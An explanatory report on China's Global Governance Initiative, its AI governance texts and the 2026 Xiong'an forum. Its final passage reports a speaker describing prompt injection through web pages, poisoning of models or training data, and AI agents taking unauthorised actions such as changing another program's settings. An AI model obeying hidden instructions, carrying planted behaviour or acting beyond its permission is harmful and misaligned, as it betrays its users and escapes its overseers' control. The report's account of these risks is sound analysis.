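# AI at the 2026 Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an and in China's Global Governance Initiative

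## What is global governance, and what had China proposed before September 2025?

On 1 September 2025 Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the Global Governance Initiative (GGI), a set of five principles for reforming the institutions through which states handle shared problems. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) lists artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the areas to take up first. In October 2026 the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a Beijing organisation for unofficial diplomacy, hosted a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called at the forum for a widely agreed structure for governing AI "soon", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat says Global Governance Initiative increasingly relevant* (2026). Most accounts of the forum come from Xinhua, China's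 state news agency, and other official Chinese outlets.

Global governance means the institutions, rules and procedures through which states and others handle problems that cross borders, without a world government. The United Nations Economist Network uses a similar definition in *Governance Futures* (2025) and counts trade, human rights, environmental protection and security among these problems. Because there is no world government, no police force can make a powerful state obey a rule it dislikes, so compliance depends largely on what states have agreed to and what they would lose by going back on it.

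"Global governance" is a loose term that often suggests companies, charities and governments coordinating on roughly equal terms. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is misleading for AI because, although many others take part in the talks, states still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out. He therefore prefers to study multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their conduct under general principles.

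Chinese officials use the phrase "governance deficit" for the gap between international problems and the ability of existing institutions to deal with them. The United Nations Economist Network made a similar complaint, writing that 20th-century institutions seem to lack the powers and capacity for today's cross-border problems, and that AI is changing societies faster than governance systems can adapt. Natorski writes that governments, companies and international bodies have produced hundreds of guides and frameworks on AI, but only a few states participate continuously in the most significant international work.

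### What binds a state and what does not

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept a legal duty not to acquire them, and international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. India and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate the treaty when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

UN General Assembly resolutions are, with few exceptions, recommendations. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US-drafted text that encourages states to promote safe and trustworthy systems. A government that ignores it breaks no law. Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) says such resolutions matter for their political and moral weight, since every UN member has a vote on them. E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* reports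 critics' view that the Assembly is a "talking shop" whose decisions reflect the lowest common denominator.

Voluntary commitments are not legally binding. At a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks. No parliament had to ratify the declaration, and any signatory could drop it without giving notice. Natorski describes the international commitments states have negotiated on AI as soft law, the usual name for rules without legal force.

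China's initiatives have less standing than any of these. One government wrote them, and they do not legally bind anyone, including China, unless other states later adopt their content in a treaty.

### The UN bodies, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the budget, recommendations on peace and security, and elections to the main councils require a two-thirds majority, while most other matters require a simple majority. In practice, members negotiate informally and adopt most resolutions without a vote. Developing countries hold most of the seats, so the Assembly is a favourable place for a government seeking their support.

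The Security Council has 15 members and can take decisions that every UN member must carry out. Five of its members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Assembly elects the other ten. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes in favour for any decision beyond procedure, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. One permanent member can therefore veto a decision that the other fourteen members support. The United Nations Economist Network says the veto has frequently blocked swift action in humanitarian emergencies and political conflicts.

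The veto is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, the Charter principle that all states have equal legal standing whatever their size or power. China often invokes this principle and also holds a veto. Amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so none of them can lose the veto without its consent.

Xinhua reported from Xiong'an that Wang Yi also wanted a fuller role for two newer groups, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). The two differ a good deal in how formally they are organised. BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has no founding treaty, budget or permanent secretariat. Its official FAQ, published under Brazil's presidency, describes the group as a forum and states explicitly that it is not an international organisation. Members take turns chairing it for a year, and their leaders admit new members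 by consensus. Its membership is also slightly unclear. *BRICS Culture Working Group Meeting 2026* (2026), a set of slides from India's Ministry of Culture, counts 11 members, including Saudi Arabia, but omits Saudi Arabia from both its timeline of accessions and its list of countries that attended a meeting in April.

BRICS mainly produces declarations. In September 2026 its leaders repeated their commitment to a more representative and accountable international system "in the spirit of extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", according to Xinhua's summary, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). The quoted phrase is standard in Chinese diplomacy and recurs in China's texts on AI.

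The SCO is a formal organisation that grew out of talks in the 1990s between China, Russia and three Central Asian states about their borders. It took its present form in 2001 and has had a charter since 2002. *Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO)*, from Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists ten members, including India, Pakistan and Iran. It also lists a secretariat in Beijing, an anti-terrorism office in Tashkent and a budget that the heads of government adopt each year. The SCO's summit in Tianjin ended on the day Xi proposed the GGI.

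A year later, in Bishkek, SCO leaders called for rules that would let all countries take part in, decide on and benefit from global governance as equals, which is close to the wording of the GGI concept paper. *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言* (2026), as carried by Xinhua, calls for safe and responsible use of AI. It also rules out deliberate misuse against human life and health or against the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of states, and stresses the importance of signing a memorandum among the members. The declaration limits support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to "SCO members that are parties" to it, so it does not oblige India and Pakistan, which are not parties, to accept the treaty.

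### Three initiatives before the GGI

Xi had put forward three broad initiatives in the four years before the GGI. The Global Development Initiative of September 2021 aims to speed up work on the UN's 2030 development goals, with priorities ranging from poverty and food to the digital economy, according to Zhang (2021) in *Letter dated 22 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, addressed to the UN Secretary-General. The Global Security Initiative of April 2022 promotes dialogue over confrontation, and its first principle, as worded by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". In *Join Hands on the Path Towards Modernization*, Xi (2023) used the Global Civilization Initiative of March 2023 to ask countries to respect the diversity of civilisations and not to impose their own values or models on others.

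AI was a minor item in this series. Zhang's paper mentions it once, next to big data and 5G. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs placed it with climate change and public health among the newer security topics covered by the security initiative's 20 priorities. China addressed AI more fully in a separate document.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier and had tightened the rules the day before, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a short text with a preamble and eleven proposals, most of them in the form "we should" or "we oppose".

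In the preamble, China asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover a faulty medical AI system as well as a hostile foreign power. Poorer countries have reason to like the equal emphasis, because it implies that worry about risks should not keep the technology from them. But China gives no rule for cases where the two aims conflict, such as a model that is very useful but dangerous to release.

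China wanted every state to have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system", which follows from the principle of sovereign equality. The phrase "social system" is politically loaded because it means that a one-party state has the same claim as a democracy. China also asked countries to share knowledge and to release AI technologies under open-source terms, so that anyone may use and alter them. A country without chips, electricity or engineers can do little with an equal right to develop AI, so China's final proposal was that developing countries should get help, though it did not specify who would pay.

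Other passages come close to what governments now call digital sovereignty, the claim that each state may control the data, infrastructure and AI development within its borders, though China did not use the phrase here. It said that suppliers of AI products must strictly obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and "social order". Both a government worried about foreign propaganda and one that wants to control what its own citizens read could welcome that language, and the text does not distinguish between them.

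China's objection to blocs is the most pointed part. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI, as well as disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It named no country, but the description closely fits the American chip controls. China also presents this general principle as a demand of developing countries as a whole, although the grievance behind it is fairly specific.

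The initiative has half a sentence on human control. It calls on organisations that research and develop AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to make systems easier to explain and trace. China did not define control, propose who would verify it or name any kind of system that developers should not build. A neighbouring proposal is more practical. It calls for a system that tests AI according to its level of risk, with different management for each tier. China also asked countries, particularly major powers, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, but did not propose a ban.

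China supported discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but did not specify what powers the institution would have. It also wanted decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between national policies. Consensus protects small states from rules that others write for them, but it also lets any participant, including China and the United States, hold up a rule it dislikes.

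### The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

China spent much of the following year turning these positions into UN texts. In July 2024, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, according to *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (Jiang, 2025), an article by a Fudan University researcher in a state-run magazine. Capacity-building here means helping countries get the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use, develop and govern AI. China issued a separate action plan on the subject in September 2024.

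The broader Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The White House had released its own AI Action Plan a few days earlier, as noted in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates technical standards in the United States.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points, and most of what it added to the 2023 text is practical. The earlier text had little on the physical infrastructure behind AI. In the 2025 plan, China called for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, and for assistance so that the Global South, a loose name for developing and emerging countries, could gain access to AI and use it. China also proposed common standards for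 energy and water efficiency, and asked public services such as health, education and transport to lead in adopting reliable systems, with regular safety assessments.

The plan also went further than the earlier call for openness. China proposed cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and possibly a global platform for sharing data. But under the plan, data should flow in a "lawful, orderly and free" manner, which leaves room for national restrictions, and only "non-sensitive" technology should circulate openly. Each government would presumably decide what counts as sensitive.

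On safety, China also called for countries to share information about risks, respond to emergencies, and set up platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. Such recognition might let developers avoid repeating similar tests in every market. For technical standards, China turned to existing bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

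The plan omits some of the sharper lines of the 2023 initiative. It drops the objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures, and calls only to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also leaves out military AI and the half-sentence on human control, although "controllability" remains among its aims. China did not explain the omissions, but it may have wanted fewer complaints about Washington in a text meant to attract partners. The plan does not withdraw the earlier initiative and, like it, has no budget, deadlines or division of labour among countries. Point 12 encourages "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories and training programmes, but does not specify what China would contribute.

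China's position on the UN became more definite. It now backed by name the scientific panel on AI and the regular dialogue between governments that UN members had agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reported that Premier Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

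## What does the Global Governance Initiative say, and where does AI come in?

China has set out the GGI in three main texts: the speech in which Xi proposed it, a concept paper the foreign ministry published the same day, and a government white paper of June 2026. All three contain the same five principles, but the later white paper covers AI in more detail than the speech. AI appears in one sentence of the speech, about a cooperation centre, while the white paper includes a short account of China's AI diplomacy.

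### The speech in Tianjin

Xi presented the initiative on 1 September 2025 at an "SCO Plus" meeting of Shanghai Cooperation Organization members, invited governments and international bodies. *Pooling the Strength of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization to Improve Global Governance* (Xi, 2025) names five principles and explains each in a few sentences: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. On the rule of law, Xi said that nobody should impose the "house rules of a few countries" on others. Chinese officials often use this phrase for the "rules-based order" that the United States and its allies defend.

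None of the five principles, as Xi worded them, mentions AI. It comes up once, later in the speech, in a list of offers to SCO countries. Xi said China was ready to build an "artificial intelligence application cooperation center" with all sides and to share the benefits of progress in AI. He gave no quantity or deadline for this offer, though he had just proposed adding 10 million kilowatts each of solar and wind power in SCO countries within five years. He described the centre as a place for applying AI and gave it no role in regulating the technology.

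SCO leaders dealt with AI rules in other documents that day. One was a separate declaration on AI, which the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The leaders supported a central role for the UN in decisions on AI, cooperation on infrastructure and training, and a balance between development and security, but qualified several of these points with references to domestic law or voluntary participation. The translation names nine of the organisation's ten members and omits India without explanation. In the summit's main declaration, the leaders also affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, as China had argued in its AI initiative two years earlier.

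### The concept paper

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs justifies the initiative in the concept paper by tracing the governance deficit to three deficiencies in existing institutions. The first is that the Global South has too little representation, which the ministry calls a historical injustice. The second is that the institutions have lost authority because states disregard the UN Charter, challenge Security Council resolutions and impose sanctions on their own. The third is that the institutions are not effective enough. It says work towards the UN's 2030 development goals is far behind schedule, climate change and the digital divide are becoming more pressing, and there are "governance gaps" in AI, cyberspace and outer space.

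AI therefore appears in the initiative as an example of weak effectiveness. The ministry complains that rules are missing but describes no particular danger from AI systems. It could as easily have put AI under representation, since, according to Natorski, few states consistently take part in the main international work on AI.

The ministry then explains the five principles, which it calls "core concepts". Under sovereign equality, states should respect each other's choice of political system, stay out of each other's domestic affairs and let every country take part in global decisions as an equal. The equality is between states, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same claim to a say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In practice, the ministry is calling for more representation for developing countries.

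The international rule of law means applying the same rules to everyone, with major countries setting the example. The ministry adds that states should write international rules in "emerging areas" on the basis of "extensive consensus". That sentence does not name AI but presumably covers it, since the ministry earlier lists AI among the "new frontiers" that lack governance. This is the closest the concept paper comes to a procedure for making AI rules.

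Multilateralism means working through the UN and other shared institutions and rejecting unilateral action. States should also avoid "all discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements". For AI, that would count against American chip controls and probably against a group of like-minded governments setting safety standards without China.

Under the people-centred approach, the purpose of institutions is to make people better off and safer. The ministry describes the people of all nations as the "fundamental actors" in global governance, but gives them no way to act except through their governments.

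The last principle is real results, or "real action" in other official translations. Under it, states should deal with urgent and long-term problems together, and developed countries should provide more resources and public goods. Developing countries should unite and "do their best for the world". China describes itself in the same paper as the biggest developing country, so the firmer duty, to provide more resources and public goods, falls on other countries.

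AI appears by name once more, in the plan for next steps. The ministry gives priority to areas where governance is "in urgent need and scant supply" and gives six examples: reform of the international financial architecture, AI, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space. It wants to find projects in these areas that can produce early results. It also says it aims to improve the existing order, not overturn it, though this claim is open to dispute.

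### What the white paper adds

On 17 June 2026, the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a much longer account, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). It restates the deficiencies and the principles, describes China's work in fields from peacekeeping to sport, and reports support for the GGI from nearly 160 countries and international organisations. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, treats the 45-page document as a consolidation of long-standing themes and finds no revolutionary ideas in it. That is mostly true of its AI passages too.

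The white paper is blunter than the concept paper about who is at fault. It accuses "a certain major power" of leaving international organisations, withdrawing funds, blocking Security Council resolutions and paralysing the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, which fits the United States. It also condemns "tech wars" and "small yards with high walls". The second phrase refers to "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of its controls on sensitive technology, including advanced chips. That complaint is missing from the 2025 action plan but returns in the white paper, outside the passages on AI.

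The information office mentions AI in five places. In the opening chapter, it lists the misuse of AI as a new security risk, which the concept paper had not done, and repeats the ministry's remark about governance gaps. Near the end, it repeats the six urgent areas from nine months earlier, in the same order. The other two passages have more substance.

One, in the chapter on principles, under the rule of law, calls for AI governance to "guard the red line of security and ethics" in a spirit of openness, shared outcomes and equal rights. A red line normally marks something nobody may do, but the information office does not define this one. It could mean a model that helps people make weapons or a system that acts without supervision. Given how broadly Chinese officials use the word "security", it could also mean content a government considers subversive. Just before this, the white paper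 urges states to "put law in place" for new domains such as the deep seas, polar regions, outer space and cyberspace. AI is not on that list, so it is unclear whether China wants binding law for it.

The longest passage is in a chapter on what China has provided to the world. It is mostly a list: the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the UN resolution and action plan on capacity-building, the broader action plan of 2025 and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. It also mentions the "Digital South" project and an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative". According to the passage, China supports a central role for the UN and a global AI governance system "with broad consensus".

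On weapons, the white paper goes further than the earlier texts. It repeats the 2023 call for prudence with military AI and adds two aims, to keep weapon systems "under human control at all times" and to prevent an AI arms race. It does not define control, so a government could claim to comply whether an officer approved each strike or merely switched the system on. The commitment also covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a civilian model that broke into a hospital network.

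In the neighbouring passage on climate, China commits itself to cutting net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035 and to raising the share of non-fossil energy above 30 percent. Other governments can check whether it has done so. The AI passage has no figure, date or test of this kind. Orange Wang, in *The white paper making China's case for new rules*, reported for the South China Morning Post that China had presented itself as a champion of rule-making for new frontiers. However, the white paper contains hardly any rules on AI. Its preface describes the GGI as a "clear and feasible roadmap", but its last chapter calls on countries to turn the GGI into "a roadmap and timeline for joint action", which is the more accurate description where AI is concerned.

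At the launch, Wang Yi said that China would explore new approaches to AI governance with other countries and was speeding up work on the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China SCIO's press release *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026). Governments signed the organization's founding agreement a month later. The agreement includes the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" and a people-centred approach, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Some of the GGI's vocabulary has therefore entered an agreement between governments, although the GGI itself is not binding.

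### The nine reform priorities

At Xiong'an in October 2026, Wang Yi said that China would organise more activities to implement nine priorities for reforming global governance. He did not list them in the foreign ministry's readout, the government's own published summary of the speech, which 李 (2026), in *王毅出席2026全球治理论坛（雄安）开幕式*, edited for a Chinese state news portal. Wang was almost certainly referring to a list he had presented in New York on 28 May to the Group of Friends of Global Governance, an informal group of more than 60 states that China convened to support the GGI. Wang (2026), in *Reform and Improve Global Governance for a Better Future*, proposed these nine:

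1. A more efficient UN, with fewer documents and meetings and with members paying what they owe.
2. A stronger Security Council, with more say for developing countries and Africa first in line.
3. Peacekeeping missions with better mandates and closer ties to regional organisations.
4. Faster development, including finance from rich countries and fair rules on climate.
5. A change of direction on human rights, rejecting the idea that they stand above sovereignty.
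6. Reform of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization.
7. Rules for AI governance.
8. Stronger governance of cyberspace and outer space.
9. Exchanges between civilisations.

AI is seventh on the list, but Wang did not present the order as a ranking. It matters more that AI has its own item. The concept paper, in its account of governance gaps, mentioned AI in the same sentence as cyberspace and outer space, which still share the eighth item. Climate and trade, also among the six urgent areas of 2025, are now part of broader items on development and economic reform.

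Under the seventh item, Wang briefly called for a people-centred approach and "AI for good", with the UN as the main channel, and wanted to stop the digital divide from widening. He also asked for "clear guardrails for the military use and governance of AI", but did not describe any. He used the rest of the item to advertise China's own projects and invite the audience to a conference in Shanghai.

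The nine priorities are China's proposals, and the group has not clearly adopted them. In New York, Wang offered them "for further discussion and consideration". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Communiqué of the Meeting of the Group of Friends* (2026), which the group issued that day, does not mention them. It refers to AI governance once, as an urgent challenge alongside peace and security, sustainable development and climate change. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the Meeting of the Group of Friends* (2026), the Chinese readout, is more positive, reporting that participants found the priorities in line with the UN's reform programme and looked forward to discussing them in depth. By October, Wang was talking about implementing them.

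### Applying the principles to a rule on releasing very capable models

Suppose a group of governments proposes that an independent laboratory must test every AI model above an agreed level of capability before its developer releases it. The laboratory would check whether the model would help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and the developer could not release a model that failed. Release includes selling access to the model and publishing its weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. None of the three Chinese texts discusses such a rule, but the five principles should apply to it.

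Sovereign equality and multilateralism imply fairly clearly that all states should decide, including the many that have no company able to build such a model, and that they should do so mainly through the UN. According to China's State Council Information Office, rules win wide recognition and "rest on solid legal ground" only when all countries participate equally. If the United States, Britain and a few allies wrote the testing rule and presented it to everyone else, China could call it one of the "house rules" that Xi objected to. Companies would have no vote. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative welcomed them as contributors to AI governance, along with universities and individual citizens, but gave them no share in decisions.

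China has been more flexible in practice. The white paper lists among China's achievements a joint statement against nuclear war by the leaders of five nuclear-weapon states, which China promoted. Those five states largely controlled the danger they were addressing, and the few countries with leading AI developers might reach a similar agreement. The principles may allow these countries to agree on a testing rule before bringing it to the UN, but the texts do not address this.

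They also do not specify the required majority. The concept paper's standard is "extensive consensus". In the bilingual version of Wang's New York speech, the Chinese is *guangfan gongshi*, which means wide agreement, not necessarily unanimity. At the UN, by contrast, adopting a text by consensus normally means no state objects strongly enough to call for a vote. If all 193 members voted, a simple majority would be 97 and a two-thirds majority 129.

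If 150 states supported the testing rule and the United States opposed it because it would delay American companies, both sides could cite the concept paper. The paper says that global governance should better reflect the interests of "the majority of countries", which suggests that 150 states are enough. But it also says that states should apply international rules without "imposition", so Washington could argue that they are not. China could make the same argument if it objected to a rule. Even if the 150 states won a vote in the General Assembly, the result would only be a recommendation, and the country with the most capable models might not join a treaty.

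The Washington Institute's *China's Global Initiatives Are Worth Taking Seriously* (2025) argues that this vagueness could give China influence and unite countries whose interests may otherwise diverge from China's. A government that wants strict limits on AI and one that wants none can both endorse "extensive consensus", and what they had agreed to would become clear only when someone proposed a specific rule.

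The texts mainly rule out methods of enforcement. In New York, Wang opposed unilateral actions and sanctions that bypass the Security Council. On that view, the United States could not cut off a Chinese developer's supply of chips as punishment for skipping the test. The Council could order measures itself, subject to a Chinese or American veto, but Wang also wanted it to avoid "forcing through contentious proposals". Inspectors would need the consent of the country they visited, because sovereign equality includes freedom from outside interference in domestic affairs.

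Countries do sometimes consent, as nuclear inspections show, and the white paper commits China to safeguarding the non-proliferation regime. But China does not propose an AI inspectorate, a duty to report test results or a penalty for breaking the rules. It asks major countries to lead by example, which here would mean that each government polices its own companies. If a developer released an untested model and its government insisted it was below the threshold, other countries would have no way to check under these texts.

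The 2023 initiative offers one partial remedy by requiring AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve. Brazil, for instance, could refuse to let a company sell an untested model there. This would work reasonably well for a paid service, but it would do little about model weights published abroad, because people in Brazil could download them without buying anything from the developer.

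The people-centred approach has more to do with the content of the rule. Testing should make people safer, but China also wants them to share in the benefits of AI, and a strict test could keep useful models away from poorer countries. The texts do not settle which aim comes first. Remarks at the white paper's launch suggest that Chinese officials might resist a strict test. Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* that Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's state planning agency, praised open-source development and rejected "closed and exclusive development models". Testing before release matters most for openly published models, because a developer that later finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies.

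The laboratories would also need funding. Under the principle of real results, developed countries should provide more resources, and China does not count itself as a developed country. Chatham House notes that the white paper contains no major new financial commitments. China does fund such causes voluntarily. The white paper puts China's Global Development and South-South Cooperation Fund at $4 billion, and Wang offered in New York to use it for global governance projects and for training members of the Group of Friends. A testing laboratory might qualify, but China has not promised to fund one.

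## What happened at the Xiong'an forum?

The forum ran from 23 to 25 October 2026. Its theme was "Rebuilding Confidence and Cooperation", and its subtitle was about reforming global governance in a changing world. Wang Yi had announced the forum in May at a meeting of the Group of Friends of Global Governance in New York, according to *China richtet Ende Oktober Xiongan Global Governance Forum aus* (2026), a German-language report from China's state radio.

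Nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and several international organisations attended the opening. About half were probably Chinese, since the head of the host institute had said a week earlier that more than 180 Chinese and more than 180 foreign guests had confirmed (Chen, 2026, *Xiongan forum to convey China’s commitment to multilateralism and global governance reform*, in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper). That is about two people per foreign country. Xinhua's *What to expect at upcoming global governance forum in China* (2026) lists a plenary session and 22 panels and roundtables in five tracks: the UN, development, economic and financial reform, new fields such as AI and outer space, and exchanges between civilisations.

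The version of the foreign ministry's readout that 李 edited names eight foreign guests. Four are former national leaders: President Bidya Devi Bhandari of Nepal, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder of Germany, and Prime Ministers Djoomart Otorbaev of Kyrgyzstan and Viorica Dăncilă of Romania. The other four hold UN posts. Barham Salih is High Commissioner for Refugees, Guy Ryder is under-secretary-general for policy, and Natalia Gherman runs the Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate. George Katrougalos advises the Human Rights Council as an independent expert on a "democratic and equitable international order".

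None of the eight represented a national government. Some serving politicians and diplomats attended the conference, including a member of the European Parliament and Malta's representative to the World Trade Organization, but hardly anyone apart from the Chinese hosts could have made commitments on behalf of a state.

### The host and the city

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs dates from 1949, when few Western governments recognised the new People's Republic. Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, wanted a channel to foreign politicians, scholars and journalists that did not depend on diplomatic relations. The institute is formally separate from the foreign ministry but works closely with it, and its presidents are usually former senior diplomats. The current president, Wu Ken, was ambassador to Germany.

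Wu chaired the opening and welcomed the guests, while the foreign minister gave the main speech and announced what the government would do. This arrangement suits a conference full of former leaders, where China could gather well-known foreigners around the GGI without first asking their governments to endorse it.

Xiong'an lies about 100 kilometres from Beijing. The government decided to build it in April 2017 to take over functions that Beijing does not need as the capital, and officials describe it as a plan for the next thousand years. According to Xinhua, Wu told reporters he wanted the world to learn about Xiong'an, "further contributing to global governance with Chinese governance", in effect offering the city as evidence that China governs well.

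Xiong'an was a convenient place to show off AI because planners could build in data systems from the start. Before the opening, delegates toured a building site and a "smart city" centre, where they saw a robot dog and smart toys, according to People's Daily Online's *Participants of 2026 Global Governance Forum (Xiong'an) visit Xiong'an New Area* (2026). Hu (2026) reported in the Global Times article *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* that the hosts explained the idea of "three cities in one" (above ground, underground and in the cloud). Participants also discussed using data from individual neighbourhoods to improve services for elderly and disabled residents. The same data could help officials watch residents closely, but Hu does not say whether anyone raised this.

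The city impressed several guests. Ryder told the Global Times that its planners kept future generations "firmly in mind" (Hu and Hu, 2026, *Xiong'an is turning bold ideas into reality*). But it is an odd model for global governance, because one government chose the site, drew up the plan and could order its own institutions to move there. No one has that kind of authority over 193 states. Andrea Renda, director of research at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, made a similar point about Europe, where nobody can rebuild cities from scratch.

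### Xi's message and Wang Yi's speech

Xi did not attend, and Wang read out his message at the opening. According to People's Daily Online's *Xi sends message to 2026 Global Governance Forum (Xiongan)* (2026), Xi wrote that deficits in peace, development, security and governance were growing, and that he had proposed the GGI to help build a "more just and equitable" system. He asked all parties to help carry out the initiative and so bring "more certainty and positive energy" to a turbulent world. The article's summary of the message contains no new proposal or reference to AI.

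Wang's speech was more specific. He set out five tasks for all countries, followed by eight things China would do itself.

The first task was to uphold the UN's central role. Wang wanted members to carry out UN80, the Secretary-General's reform programme for the organisation's 80th anniversary, and to help the Security Council respond faster to crises. The second was fairness and justice. He asked major countries to take the lead in treating others as equals and keeping their word, and all countries to settle disputes peacefully. He also repeated the first principle of Xi's 2022 security initiative.

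The third task was to strengthen the Global South. Wang called for more developing countries on the Security Council and for financial reform on the timetable governments had already agreed. The fourth task was open development, with the World Trade Organization at the centre of the trading system. He said protectionism was like carrying firewood to put out a fire.

AI came under the fifth task, rules for emerging fields, together with the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space. Wang called for a widely agreed framework that would keep AI under human control.

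Xinhua published the eight Chinese measures separately:

1. Host the 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, and promote a regional free trade area.
2. Keep taking part in UN reform and support a leaner, more efficient organisation.
3. Hold more events with the Group of Friends on the nine reform priorities, and recruit new members.
4. Promote the treaty on marine life in the high seas, and bid for its secretariat to be in Xiamen, a port in south-eastern China.
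5. "Correct" the course of global human rights work by giving the right to development a prominent place, and train specialists from developing countries.
6. Publish a Chinese position paper on governing outer space.
7. Publish a progress report on China's AI capacity-building plan.
8. Set up a Global Governance Research Centre, which will publish a "Global Governance Index" and annual reports.

The list is fairly modest. China was already due to host APEC in November, and the second and third measures mostly continue existing work. The sixth and seventh were documents that China released at the forum, according to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Xiamen's bid is easier to check than most of the other measures, because the treaty's members will either choose the city or not. The fifth measure could matter more than its place on the list suggests. People's Daily Online's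 *China announces actions to further improve global governance* (2026) translates its verb as "rectification", and moving development up the human rights agenda could leave less room for criticism of how governments treat their opponents.

Only the seventh measure dealt directly with AI, and it reviewed two years of past work. None of the measures included a new AI fund, training target or safety project. Wang gave the most attention to AI's future in the fifth task, which he addressed to every country.

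### The AI sessions

One of the five tracks covered AI, cyberspace and outer space. Xinhua described a seminar on spreading the benefits of AI, chaired by Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. She said earlier technological revolutions had often widened the gap between rich and poor countries, and participants should discuss how to avoid this with AI. The Global Times reporters saw strong attendance at the AI sessions and lively questions about public services, older industries and security. They did not publish a record of the discussions, and most of their quotes came from interviews with participants.

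Renda was interested in how people use AI. He told the Global Times that China was a pioneer in applying it to particular industries and public services. He thought this was relevant to Europe, where energy is expensive and much of the industry is long established, so he would rather use AI to strengthen existing firms than to replace them. He also told Hu and Hu that he was determined to take home some of Xiong'an's achievements, along with "any of the challenges". His praise was conditional on local people controlling their data and sharing in the value that companies and governments create with it.

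Pan Jingyu, who runs the China-SCO Countries AI Application Cooperation Center, said that cheap Chinese models and open-source development had challenged the dominance of a few large technology companies and could let poorer countries skip stages of digital development. The centre appears to be the one Xi offered to build in Tianjin a year earlier.

He was more worried about security, according to Hu, and described two kinds of threat. In one, people use AI as a weapon. Language models lower the skill an attacker needs, so someone who could not have written a program to break into a hospital's network might now write one with a model's help.

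The other kind arises from weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Pan gave three examples. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's. In model poisoning, someone tampers with a model or its training data so that it misbehaves later. The third example was unauthorised action by agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. An agent told to repair one program might change another's settings without permission.

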